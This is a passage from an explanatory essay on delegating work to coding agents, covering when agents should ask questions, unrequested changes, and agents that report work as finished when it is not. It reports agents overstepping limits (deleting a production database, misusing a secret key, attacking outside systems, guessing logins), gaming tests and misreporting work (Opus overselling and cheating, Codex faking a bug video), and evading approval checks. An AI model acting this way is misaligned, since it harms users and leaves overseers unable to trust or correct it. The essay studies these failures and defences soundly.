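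Agents also seem to do better when they ask their questions before they start coding. When Li and colleagues let Luna and Flash question the client while coding, instead of only beforehand, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the agents confused new answers with assumptions they had already built into the code. Luna and Flash were two of the three lowest scorers in the main comparison, so stronger models might cope better.

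But asking everything at the very start doesn't work either. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, without access to the database, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent has to look around before it can know what is missing. This is compatible with the SWE-Clar findings, because the agents there could read the project files during the question phase. It seems best for an agent to read the files first, then ask its questions, then build.

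### What happens in ordinary use

Benchmarks that omit requirements on purpose cannot show how often real requests are vague. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. A language model sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. "Expert nitpickers" keep to one goal and correct the details. "Vague requesters" leave the goal underspecified and let the agent make the decisions. "Mind changers" switch goals partway through. The remaining sessions are classed as "other".

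Expert nitpickers were the most common type, even in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the committed code. In those sessions, nitpickers accounted for 36.7% and mind changers for 4.6%, which leaves 58.7% for vague requesters and "other" together. Neither of those two groups can be larger than the nitpickers, so vague requesters must make up between 22% and 37%. The range is rough because the model's labels matched human labels in only 69 of 100 test sessions, but it suggests that vague delegation is common but not the norm.

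Most sessions also went fairly well. Another model rated each one for success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored 50 or more, with an average of 73. Human raters gave similar scores on a sample of 100. The true average is probably lower, because the logs leave out sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. If those made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 59. Developers who volunteer their logs are also not typical. Still, the scores are evidence against the more pessimistic argument for worry, because they suggest that people who start with an incomplete request usually end up with something they can use.

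Users steer the agent toward what they want largely by correcting it. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back on about half of their prompts. In some of those cases they were reporting plain bugs, which no question would have prevented. In the rest, they supplied information or rejected a choice after the agent had acted on a guess.

Some evidence of unformed preferences comes from the step that ends Claude Code's planning mode and starts the coding. In the logs, this step makes up only 0.1% of the agents' actions, yet it was the last action before 14.7% of the users' interruptions. Many people evidently find out that they disagree with a plan when they read it, and a question beforehand might not have produced the objection.

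### The case against asking

Questions take time from the person who delegated the work to save time. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand, and their scoring reflects this. They combine recall, the share of blockers the agent asks about, with precision, the share of its questions that address a blocker:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

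An agent that uncovers four of five blockers by asking fifty questions has 80% recall but about 8% precision, so it scores under 15%.

Many guesses are also easy to reverse. The median turn in the Claude Code sessions lasted about 20 seconds. If the agent picks the wrong label for a button, the user sees it almost at once and types a correction, which takes no longer than answering a question would have. In a conversation like that, it may be sensible for an agent to ask rarely.

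An agent can often find the answer itself. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 made up for some of the missing detail by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions. This takes more time and compute, but it doesn't interrupt the user.

The wording of requests may also matter less than it seems. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) examined 45,769 repair tasks that an agent had attempted several times each. The spread of the correct change and the size of the codebase predicted failure far better than the language of the request, which mattered mainly for tasks of middling difficulty. However, their language measures count things like ambiguous pronouns and long chains of "and", and a request can be easy to parse but still omit the refund policy. The study is a good reason not to fuss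 over phrasing, but it provides little evidence about missing facts.

### When a question is worth its cost

These objections don't favour silence in general. They suggest weighing each question by what a wrong guess would cost. An agent should ask when

a × p × L > c

where p is the chance that its guess is wrong, L is the cost of finding and undoing the mistake, a is the chance that the person's answer will settle the matter, and c is the cost of the question, including the wait for a reply.

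Suppose, for example, that a question takes five minutes of someone's attention and that the person certainly knows the answer. The agent is unsure which date format to use in a log file and has an even chance of being wrong, but a fix would take two minutes. The expected loss from guessing is one minute, so it should guess. Now suppose the agent is 90% sure that each customer account belongs to one person and not to a company, but a mistake would mean three working days of rebuilding, or 1,440 minutes. The expected loss is 144 minutes, so it should ask. An agent that asks only when it feels uncertain would get both cases wrong, because its uncertainty matters less than how much work depends on the answer.

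If the requester hasn't formed a preference about the calendar, asking about it is wasted effort, however much depends on the choice. The agent would do better to show two versions.

L is easy to underestimate because it includes finding the mistake. Reversing the wrong refund policy may take a minute once someone notices it, but if nobody does, the hotel pays out the wrong refunds for months. Some mistakes can't be reversed at all, such as when an agent guesses wrong about which records to delete.

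Whether to ask or guess also depends on the length of the run. In a conversation with short turns, L is usually small and guessing is fine. During an overnight run, L rises because the agent may build hours of work on a wrong guess, but c rises too, because the person is asleep and a question could hold everything up until morning. The best time to ask is therefore just before the person leaves, with all the questions in one message so that the person is interrupted only once. A written specification can answer many of them even earlier. For gaps that turn up later, the agent can take whichever option is easiest to undo, carry on, and list the choice in its report.

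### Training agents to make the judgment

No agent knows p or L exactly, but researchers have begun to train models to estimate whether a question will be useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but could not affect the choice, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could.

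Their method scores a question by how much it improves the result:

value of asking = expected result if the agent asks − expected result if it proceeds

To estimate this, they take one point in a conversation and run the rest of the task several times from there, with the same simulated user and hidden goal. In some runs the agent asks a particular question first, and in others it proceeds without asking. If the runs with the question score 0.7 on average and the others 0.5, the question was worth 0.2. A small model, which the researchers call the controller, learns to predict these differences. It picks the question with the highest predicted value and has the agent ask it only if that value is above zero. Any penalty the benchmark applies for asking counts against the result, so the rule resembles the inequality above, except that the controller learns the trade-off from outcomes instead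 of estimating p, L and c separately.

The main agent trains on the same runs. As it gets better at using answers, or at managing without them, the value of a question changes, so the researchers keep collecting new comparisons. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the method had the highest average score in all ten settings and beat the strongest alternative by up to 13.2 percentage points. The trained agent also did better than the original when the researchers switched the controller off. But most of the tasks were things like planning travel or serving customers, and it is uncertain how well the results carry over to large codebases, where a single run takes far longer and costs far more to repeat.

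Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward for coding and database tasks. A question earned the model 0.3 points if it addressed a blocker and lost it 0.1 if it did not, so asking gained points on average whenever the chance of hitting a blocker was above one in four. The model also earned a bonus at the end for the share of blockers it had uncovered. A model with 32 billion parameters learned to ask more relevant questions and solved more tasks, and training on either database or software engineering tasks also helped with the other. This reward makes sense in a benchmark where every blocker is essential, but in an ordinary codebase, where many gaps don't matter, it would encourage a model to ask about them anyway. Huang and colleagues' comparison of outcomes is designed to avoid this problem.

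Both methods depend on a simulated user whose goal is fixed before the conversation starts. They can teach a model to draw out a missing fact, but a user who decides what they want only after seeing the first version has no fixed goal to score the runs against.

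## Doing more than was asked

An agent can also respond to an open request by doing too much. If the hotel asks for a more reliable booking system, the agent might fix the crash that the staff complained about, then redesign the calendar and add a page of statistics. The redesign and the statistics page are extra changes, which the request didn't cover. The agent might also find that half-finished bookings cause the crash and delete them from the live database. Even if this stops the crashes, it is an unauthorised action because the hotel never gave permission for it.

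Extra changes usually sit in a working copy until someone reviews them, so they mostly just give the reviewer more to read. An unauthorised action can take effect immediately, before anyone sees a pull request. The argument for worry includes the labour of checking an agent's work, but checking afterwards can't restore deleted bookings.

An action can help with a request and still be unauthorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a simulated task in which a user asked why notifications were arriving twice. The agent took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. Reading them may have helped with the debugging, but nothing in the conversation authorised the agent to use the key.

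Broad goals make both kinds of excess more likely because they state an aim but no limits. Deleting bookings plainly has nothing to do with a request to change a button's label to "Reserve", but almost any step can count as serving a request to make the system reliable, including a redesign, a change to the server's settings or a purge of old records. The mistake is to assume that a step is allowed because it would help. According to OpenAI, misbehaviour in coding mostly comes from eagerness to finish combined with reading instructions as permitting anything they don't clearly forbid. The hotel can't fix that by listing everything it forbids, because it doesn't know what the agent will think of.

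### Extra changes in everyday use

Developers train models to take initiative partly because users complain when an agent checks in too often, but *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) describes a drawback. During a series of unusual machine-learning experiments, Claude would respond to an offhand remark or a question meant for later by changing several variables in the next run without mentioning it, so Breunig had to find the changes and repeat the run. Models from other developers behaved the same way. Written instructions to freeze the variables and test one thing at a time largely solved the problem.

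Breunig argues that a model fills gaps in its instructions with whatever was typical in its training, which suits ordinary web development but fails on novel work. A person must therefore specify anything that should differ from the model's default. This is one practitioner's experience, but it offers an innocent explanation for the claims, common in November 2026, that Claude was deliberately sabotaging people's projects. Breunig had seen no full logs or repeatable experiments to support those claims, and unwanted initiative can look much like sabotage to an observer.

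Meta measured how common extra changes are by using a language model to classify about 42,800 sessions in which its developers worked with a coding agent (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, *Wink*, 2026).

| Misbehaviour | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 15.95% |
| Failed tool calls that the agent did not correct | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.62% |
| Repetitive loops | 5.21% |
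| Any of these | 29.2% |

The researchers call the first and third rows together specification drift. The 6.62% probably understates how often agents did more than was asked, because the first row also includes agents that edited too much while doing what the user asked. The researchers wanted at least 80% of the classifier's flags to be right, but they don't report how many cases it missed. The newer of two Claude models made unrequested changes in 5.2% of sessions, compared with 6.55% for the older one.

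Their recovery system, Wink, runs a second model alongside the agent. Every few steps, while the agent keeps working, the second model reads the record of the session so far. If it finds misbehaviour, it inserts a reminder into the agent's conversation, such as an instruction to return to the original task. The user doesn't see the reminder.

Another model judged from the agent's next 15 steps whether the agent had recovered. Agents recovered in 90.9% of the sessions with one reminder and 79.1% of those with several. For specification drift alone, the figures were 87.8% and 78.5%. These rates probably overstate Wink's effectiveness, because there was no comparison group. Nanda and colleagues noticed that when a reminder arrived late, the agent had sometimes already corrected itself.

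A 15-day trial gives a better estimate and shows a real but small gain. Wink ran for half of the traffic, where engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session and the agents used 5.3% fewer tokens than in the other half. In a separate comparison, reminders cut the share of checks that found misbehaviour from 18.6% to 15.1%. The agent ignored the reminder in 37% of the failed recoveries that the researchers examined, making this the most common cause of failure. If a reminder arrives a few steps late, the agent may still be able to revert an edit, but the reminder can't restore a deleted database.

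### Guessing which thing to change

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests actions with more serious consequences. Its 69 families of tasks come from the routine work of running software, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

Each family had 32 versions of the request, for 2,208 requests in all. The versions varied in intent, target and blast radius, meaning how far the damage from a mistake could spread. Intent had four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague wish with hints that the system was live. Target also had four, from the exact name of one object to phrases like "the old one" that fit several. Blast radius had two, with the same operation on either a contained system or a shared one. The correct action and the rest of the environment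 stayed the same across each family's versions.

The agents worked in isolated containers and could act without confirmation. A program compared the state before and after each run. A run counted as a safe success if the agent did only what was intended. It counted as an overstep if the agent acted on the wrong target, exceeded the scope (for example, by running a broader command than necessary), or both. When an agent took no action, a language model classified its final message as a question, a refusal or a deferral, such as a plan or a dry run.

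| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep | Asked | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 2.2% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 0.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but this range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also the most oversteps because it acted in 83% of runs, and a benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it first.

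Safe successes fell most when the target was unclear. When the request named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes and 9.6% hit a wrong target. With the vaguest references, 8.6% were safe successes and 75.1% hit a wrong target. Unclear intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Even when the target was named exactly, agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

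Blast radius made almost no difference, with agents acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. In the rule for when to ask, a × p × L > c, these agents responded somewhat to p, the chance of being wrong, and hardly at all to L, the harm from being wrong.

Agents may also ask fewer questions when the intent is as vague as "make it good". They asked more often as the target became less clear, but Claude Code with Haiku asked in 63.1% of runs at the second-vaguest level of intent and only 49.6% at the vaguest. An unclear target is probably easier to ask about, because an agent that sees three old branches can ask which one the person means, while vague intent gives it no list of options to ask about.

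Ji and colleagues recommend a harness with a built-in tool for asking the user, since Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. But the model overstepped just as often in both, and its safe successes fell from 25.3% in OpenCode to 15.5% in Codex. The extra questions apparently replaced some good actions and some deferrals, not the bad actions. A tool for asking is useful, but on this evidence it doesn't make an agent ask at the right moments.

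How often agents exceeded the scope also varied by the kind of system. They did so in 14.4% of runs on tasks like managing a list of issues, where a mistake affects a single object. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic settings and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect every service that shares it.

These rates don't predict how often such accidents happen at work, because three-quarters of the requests were deliberately unclear about the target, most of the models were small, and real teams often require confirmation. The comparisons between versions of a request are more informative than the totals, because only the wording changed. People also delete the wrong thing. GitLab's loss of a production database in 2017, one of the incidents behind the tasks, happened long before coding agents existed.

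### What developers call overeagerness

AI developers now measure this behaviour before releasing a model. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra write a new one while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then rated the result for severity. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

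Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's flags affected 0.063% of tasks, or about one in 1,600. If that rate carried over to its own systems, a team that gave its agent 20 such tasks a day would see a serious case roughly every 80 working days. At Meta's rate of 6.62%, the same team would see unrequested changes more than once a day. Milder flags, which include overstated confidence and false claims of success, affected 13.62% of Astra's tasks.

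Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, measures "reckless tool-use", which covers consequential actions that go beyond the request and could have hard-to-reverse side effects. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less than earlier models did, but it was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass a step that needed human approval. It also probed the limits of its permissions less than Opus 5 did. Anthropic considers this weak evidence of overeagerness rather than a drive for more control.

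Anthropic monitored its internal use of Fable 5.1 and found the model circumventing a restriction to reach a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or single responses. This doesn't show that it is safer than Astra, at 0.063%, because a task can contain many completions and the two companies looked for different things.

Training can produce this behaviour by accident when it rewards a model for finishing a task but not for noticing that it lacks permission. Anthropic found that some of its practice environments for computer use showed a login screen without supplying the login details, and rewarded the model for guessing them. The habit carried over to environments without that flaw. In a later audit, about half of the computer-use environments rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible, and Anthropic withdrew those from future training until it could fix them.

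Stating a limit helps a great deal, though it doesn't always work. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside systems in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When one line in the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

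Laboratory rates may not carry over to ordinary work, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so test awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The effect of test awareness is less clear for Anthropic's models. Mythos 5.2, which replaced Mythos 5.1 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), appeared to recognise a test and let that influence a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). Anthropic has published little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

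### The PocketOS deletion

Ji and colleagues summarise a 2026 incident in which a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. The agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. The user meant the work to stay there, but nothing in the instruction enforced that. The agent acted on the production system, which customers were using, and deleted both the database and the backups of its storage volumes, disrupting the rental businesses that relied on PocketOS.

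Ji and colleagues' account is short and second-hand. It doesn't explain why an agent with a staging task could reach production, or how much data the company eventually recovered. They use the case to illustrate an underspecified instruction, and a clearer one might have prevented the deletion. But the outcome also depended on the agent having far too much access: it could reach the live system, delete the database without anyone's approval, and delete the backups too. If any one of these had been blocked, the same misunderstanding would have done much less harm.

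### Limiting what an agent can reach

The most direct protection is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An agent that works on the hotel's calendar might be able to edit code and read a sample of bookings, but have no password for the live database. Then it can't change live bookings, however it interprets "reliable". The drawback is that someone has to work out in advance what the task needs, which is hardest when the goal is broad. If they allow too little, an overnight run may stop at midnight because it lacks one permission. Agents can also grant access themselves. In another of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked for an hourly helper to repair failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission across three connected systems.

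Isolated copies let an agent make mistakes that affect nobody. The hotel can give the agent a duplicate of the booking system and let it delete anything. But running a copy costs money, keeping it current takes work, and the hotel should remove guests' personal details from it first. The copy may also not reproduce the fault the agent is looking for, if the crash happens only under Saturday evening traffic. It also has to be actually isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems because someone had mistakenly connected a supposedly offline test to the internet.

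Backups don't stop an agent from doing damage, but they can make deleted data recoverable. They must be stored where the agent cannot delete them, which was evidently not the case at PocketOS. They take up storage, and someone has to practise restoring them, because an untested backup may not work. If backups run nightly, a deletion at six in the evening still loses most of a day's bookings. Backups also can't undo actions such as emailing every guest.

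A spending limit caps what an agent can use in model fees, rented computing or purchases. It is a good defence against loops, which Nanda and colleagues found in about one session in 20. It also limits the damage from unauthorised transactions, which were Astra's most common unwanted outcome in OpenAI's deliberately tricky office tests, at 6.8%. However, a run may hit the limit halfway through a change and leave the code worse than before. A spending limit also doesn't prevent harmful actions that cost almost nothing, such as deleting a database.

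### Asking for approval

Requiring approval for irreversible steps keeps a person in charge of the most important decisions. In the same office tests, OpenAI compared models with and without a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. Astra started with a lower rate of unwanted outcomes and improved much less, from 3.4% to 3.0%. It had taken no destructive actions even without the policy.

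One weakness of approval prompts is that people stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, a figure that Ji and colleagues cite as a sign of pressure to reduce confirmations. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. It doesn't measure how many of the harmful requests people approve, which is the number needed to judge whether approval works.

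Users can easily get into the habit of approving requests without checking them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a user spends five seconds on each, the user will spend about 83 minutes approving harmless requests for every harmful one, and five seconds may not be enough to recognise it. If the agent asks only before irreversible steps, and these make up one request in 50, the user sees 20 requests and can spend a full minute on each, for a total of 20 minutes. This works only if the harmful request is among the 20, so someone has to decide correctly beforehand which steps need approval. A command that looks routine, such as a change to a shared setting, could be wrongly left out.

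Ji and colleagues suggest a similar division by type of system. They consider full autonomy reasonable where a mistake affects only one object, but want a person to approve changes to deployment, traffic and capacity. They also want the operating system to block or hold the most dangerous actions regardless of the model's output, because a limit that works only if the agent follows it fails when the agent misreads the task.

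Another way to spare people's attention is to let a model do the first review. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, uses a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous, and Codex has a similar reviewer for some commands. Anthropic describes rare attempts to get around restrictions, several of which auto mode stopped. But the classifier can also let dangerous calls through, or interrupt work by blocking safe ones.

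How the agent asks for approval also matters. If it shows the hotel's manager a database command and a button marked "Allow", the manager has no basis for judging the request. If it instead lists the forty bookings it proposes to delete, with a reason for each, the manager can notice that one belongs to a guest who arrives on Friday.

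## When work looks finished but is not

Someone who comes back to a run after six hours will judge it mostly by the agent's closing message and a quick look at the result. Permissions and backups don't protect against a misleading message, because an agent can stay within every limit and still leave out half the job.

### What apparent success means

Apparent success is work that looks complete and sound to whoever judges it, whether or not it is. Good work normally looks this way too, so apparent success is a problem only when the appearance is false. Suppose the hotel asks an agent to make refunds work for every kind of booking. The hard part is group bookings, which guests pay for in instalments. The agent could wrongly report success in several ways.

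The agent could make an honest error. For example, it might build and test everything but miss a fault that appears only when the clocks change. Its report would be wrong, but it would match what the agent saw.

It could lie. The tests for group refunds fail, and the report says they passed.

The agent could cheat on the check, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, the agent might change the failing test to expect the wrong refund, so the test passes even though the refund is still wrong.

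The agent could also oversell the work. For example, it might skip group bookings, list eleven things it finished, and mention "extended booking types" under future improvements. Every sentence in that summary is true and the agent hasn't tampered with the tests, but the manager will think that refunds work.

A log of the run can distinguish some of these cases. If the log shows that a test failed and the agent reported that it passed, the agent did not make an honest error. The log is much less useful for deciding whether the agent left something out to mislead. More testing catches honest errors and locking the tests prevents some cheating, but neither exposes a missing feature that nobody wrote a test for.

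### Greenblatt's account of Opus 4.5 and 4.6

The fullest description of overselling is in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, based the article mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. His tasks were unusually hard, often involved research instead of ordinary programming, and often ran for a long time with no person involved. He expects these problems to be much rarer when someone works closely with an agent on typical software.

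On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and reported that it had finished. The missing parts were usually the harder ones, whose completeness was difficult to judge at a glance. In one small project, Greenblatt asked it to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. The agent skipped substantial parts without saying so. Its reports tended to contain long lists of completed work, sometimes with tick marks, that made the work look thorough but gave little information.

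It also stopped early, often just before its context window filled up. Opus 4.6, which has a window five times as large at 1 million tokens, kept going longer but still tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens.

When something went wrong, the agents often played it down or left it out. One agent ran an existing script to set up new development machines. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent said the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. Another agent built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but each question gave away one of the intermediate answers. The agent showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning this. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately.

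Agents also relaxed fuzzy or complicated constraints, sometimes without saying so, and the easier version of the task was typically worthless. In security research, for instance, it can be sensible to simulate some steps of an attack while working on the others, but models sometimes presented a mostly simulated attack as a complete one.

In Greenblatt's use, Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5 but cheated much more, in well over half of the runs on some kinds of task. The comparison is not clean, because he changed what he was working on at around the time he switched models. In one case, several agents worked separately on raising a score, and one got a high score by blatantly cheating. Another agent merged their approaches and described the differences without flagging the cheating. Greenblatt wasted time on the merged version before he asked the agent, which then told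 him about the cheating immediately.

The easiest remedy is therefore to ask the agent directly. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted that it had not. Asking is less reliable for cheating. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned models that had tried to cheat, they admitted it only some of the time, and they called the attempt wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some described the action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A question about cheating is harder to answer because the agent has to agree with the questioner about what counts as cheating, as well as compare its work with the instructions.

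### A refactoring that left the old code running

One of Greenblatt's cases shows how a report can mislead without containing an obvious lie. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a Python program to async, a style of programming that lets a program work on one job while another is waiting. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The agent first wrote a plan that listed the changes, included testing, and made it fairly clear that the whole program should use async.

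The agent then wrote async versions of most of the functions. But it left the program using the old versions, didn't add any interruptions and didn't test anything. The existing tests still passed, because the code they ran had not changed.

The report called this an "additive approach" and said the old versions remained "for backward compatibility". Keeping old functions so that other programs don't break is normal engineering practice, so the phrase made an unfinished job sound like a careful decision. Greenblatt did a quick check and found that things didn't work. He asked the agent how the program now worked, and its answer didn't mention the missing parts. The agent didn't say that it hadn't converted the program to async until he asked whether it had.

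He then told the agent explicitly to remove the old versions and use async everywhere. It did part of this and again didn't mention the rest. He needed several more prompts to check for unfinished work.

Greenblatt suspects that the model kept the old functions because the existing tests called them. If training had penalised the model for changing tests and for making them fail, keeping those functions was the safest course. If so, penalties meant to prevent cheating may have contributed to work that only looked finished.

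Another user reported the same pattern in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Opus 4.6 would add a new version of a function, move some of the code to it and report that the refactoring was complete. This user had never seen it finish a refactoring involving more than about 100 places in the code. It also broke tests several times a week and then described the failures as pre-existing, almost never checking whether they were.

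### Trying to make an agent finish

Greenblatt started with written instructions that told the agent to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early. It often ignored them.

He then added an exit checklist that required the agent to check, before stopping, whether it had followed its instructions. This helped somewhat, and it helped more when the agent also had to start a separate reviewer agent. But when the reviewer found something missing, the working agent might say that the missing part was a documented limitation or future work, or that it had no time, although there was no time limit. It also tended to fix a few problems and skip the remaining steps, so he had to make it restart the checklist after each round of fixes.

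He enforced the checklist with a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to end its run and can send it back to work. The agent could stop only by printing a particular statement, something like a promise that it had thoroughly completed the task and the checklist, and it sometimes printed the statement when it wasn't true. The completion phrase in the simplest "Ralph Wiggum" loops has the same weakness, because printing a phrase is much easier than doing the work. In the async case, a hook could have searched the code for calls to the old functions, and that check would have been harder to pass without doing the work. For a goal like "make it good", there may be nothing comparable to search for.

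Giving an agent a budget also had a drawback, because Greenblatt found that the agent used it as a reason to stop. He thinks it helps to set budgets higher than he would otherwise want. He also came to believe that instructions should avoid any hint of hurry.

An outer planning agent also helped. It split the project into smaller tasks, assigned them to working agents, reviewed the results and created a new task for anything missing. Each new worker could start with an empty context window, so the project no longer depended on keeping one long session going. However, this approach was slower and produced more bloat, and the reviewing agents sometimes accepted overstated reports.

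The right amount of checking also depended on the model. A very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6 worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive steps, but without one it often skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist with separate checks outside the agent. He estimates that, where the problems were worst, measures tailored to the case resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another. Working out those measures took human judgment, which is part of the work delegation was supposed to save.

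A larger experiment also found that instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but only 26.1% without cheating. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so one or two runs could account for some of those increases.

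### Evidence from other users

Greenblatt's account is one person's experience, and his explanations of what drives the models are guesses. Other people have reported similar behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of them, reward hacking in 6.0% and tampering with tests in 1.2%. Most of the reports (78.8%) describe negligible or minor harm. Nobody verified the reports or counted the sessions that went well, so we can't tell from them how common the behaviour is. They also probably omit the most successful cases of overselling, because users who never notice it can't report it.

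Two detailed cases show what it takes to notice that work is unfinished. The programmer Dan Luu describes the first in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026). In 2025 he asked Codex to find which change within a range of dates had introduced a user interface bug. Codex named a change made after that range, which was impossible. When he pointed this out, it made one or two more obviously wrong suggestions, then a plausible one. He asked it to prove or disprove this theory, and Codex said it had written a test that confirmed the theory.

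Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the real application. Codex falsely said that it lacked permission to do this, but offered to record an automated browser before and after the change. The video was convincing, with the feature working before the change and broken after it. Something still seemed off to Luu, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that Codex had faked the demonstration by building an artificial browser environment that produced the appearance of the bug.

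Programmers often test in simplified environments, and an honest error could start with one that behaves differently from the real environment. That doesn't explain the false claim about permissions, or an environment made to show the expected result. Each time Luu asked for stronger evidence, Codex gave him something more persuasive, and only his own test settled the matter. He still went on to use agents much more heavily. He continues to find videos useful for screening bug reports, and gets better results when agents separately examine the video and the code that produced it.

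In the second case, a developer raced Claude Code on a tedious job. A company wanted to change how its server handled requests, but the change could leak data from one user's request into another's. The job was to search more than a million lines of code, list every place this could happen, and write a failing test for as many as practical. The developer gave Claude detailed instructions and a known example of a leak, then did the same job in a separate copy of the code.

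The developer finished in about four hours, despite stopping often to help Claude. After seven hours and 100 million tokens, Claude still hadn't finished, though it had declared success several times and wrongly said the code was safe for the change. In its first report, Claude described two critical problems and supported them with two failing tests, as requested. But the tests would have failed on any code because they effectively asserted that true was false. Claude also reported that the application had no leaks of a particular type, although the example in the instructions was of that type.

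After a correction, Claude wrote one script to list the objects that could be shared between requests and another to list those that stored data. The combined list was empty, so Claude again reported that there were no such leaks. It needed several more rounds to produce a usable list of a few hundred places to inspect.

This looks more like misplaced trust than deception. Claude wrote tools, ran them and accepted whatever they returned, even when the known example was missing from the output. The developer's own version of the same tool was about 40 lines long and not especially complicated. The goal was quite precise, so not every failure of this kind can be blamed on vague goals. The developer did not conclude that agents were useless, and estimated that AI was already producing more than 95% of the code they wrote or delegated, most of it exploratory or routine.

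### Why agents do this

One explanation is that training rewards what graders can detect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program, person or other model grades each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, training can't favour one over the other.

A simple calculation shows why the result might be skipped work and silence about it. Let p be the chance that a model gets a hard part right if it tries, and d the chance that the grader notices if the model leaves that part out and doesn't say so. Suppose that the work scores 1 if the grader finds nothing wrong and 0 otherwise, and that the grader always spots a failed attempt. Trying then earns p on average and quietly skipping earns 1 − d, so skipping pays better when

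1 − d > p

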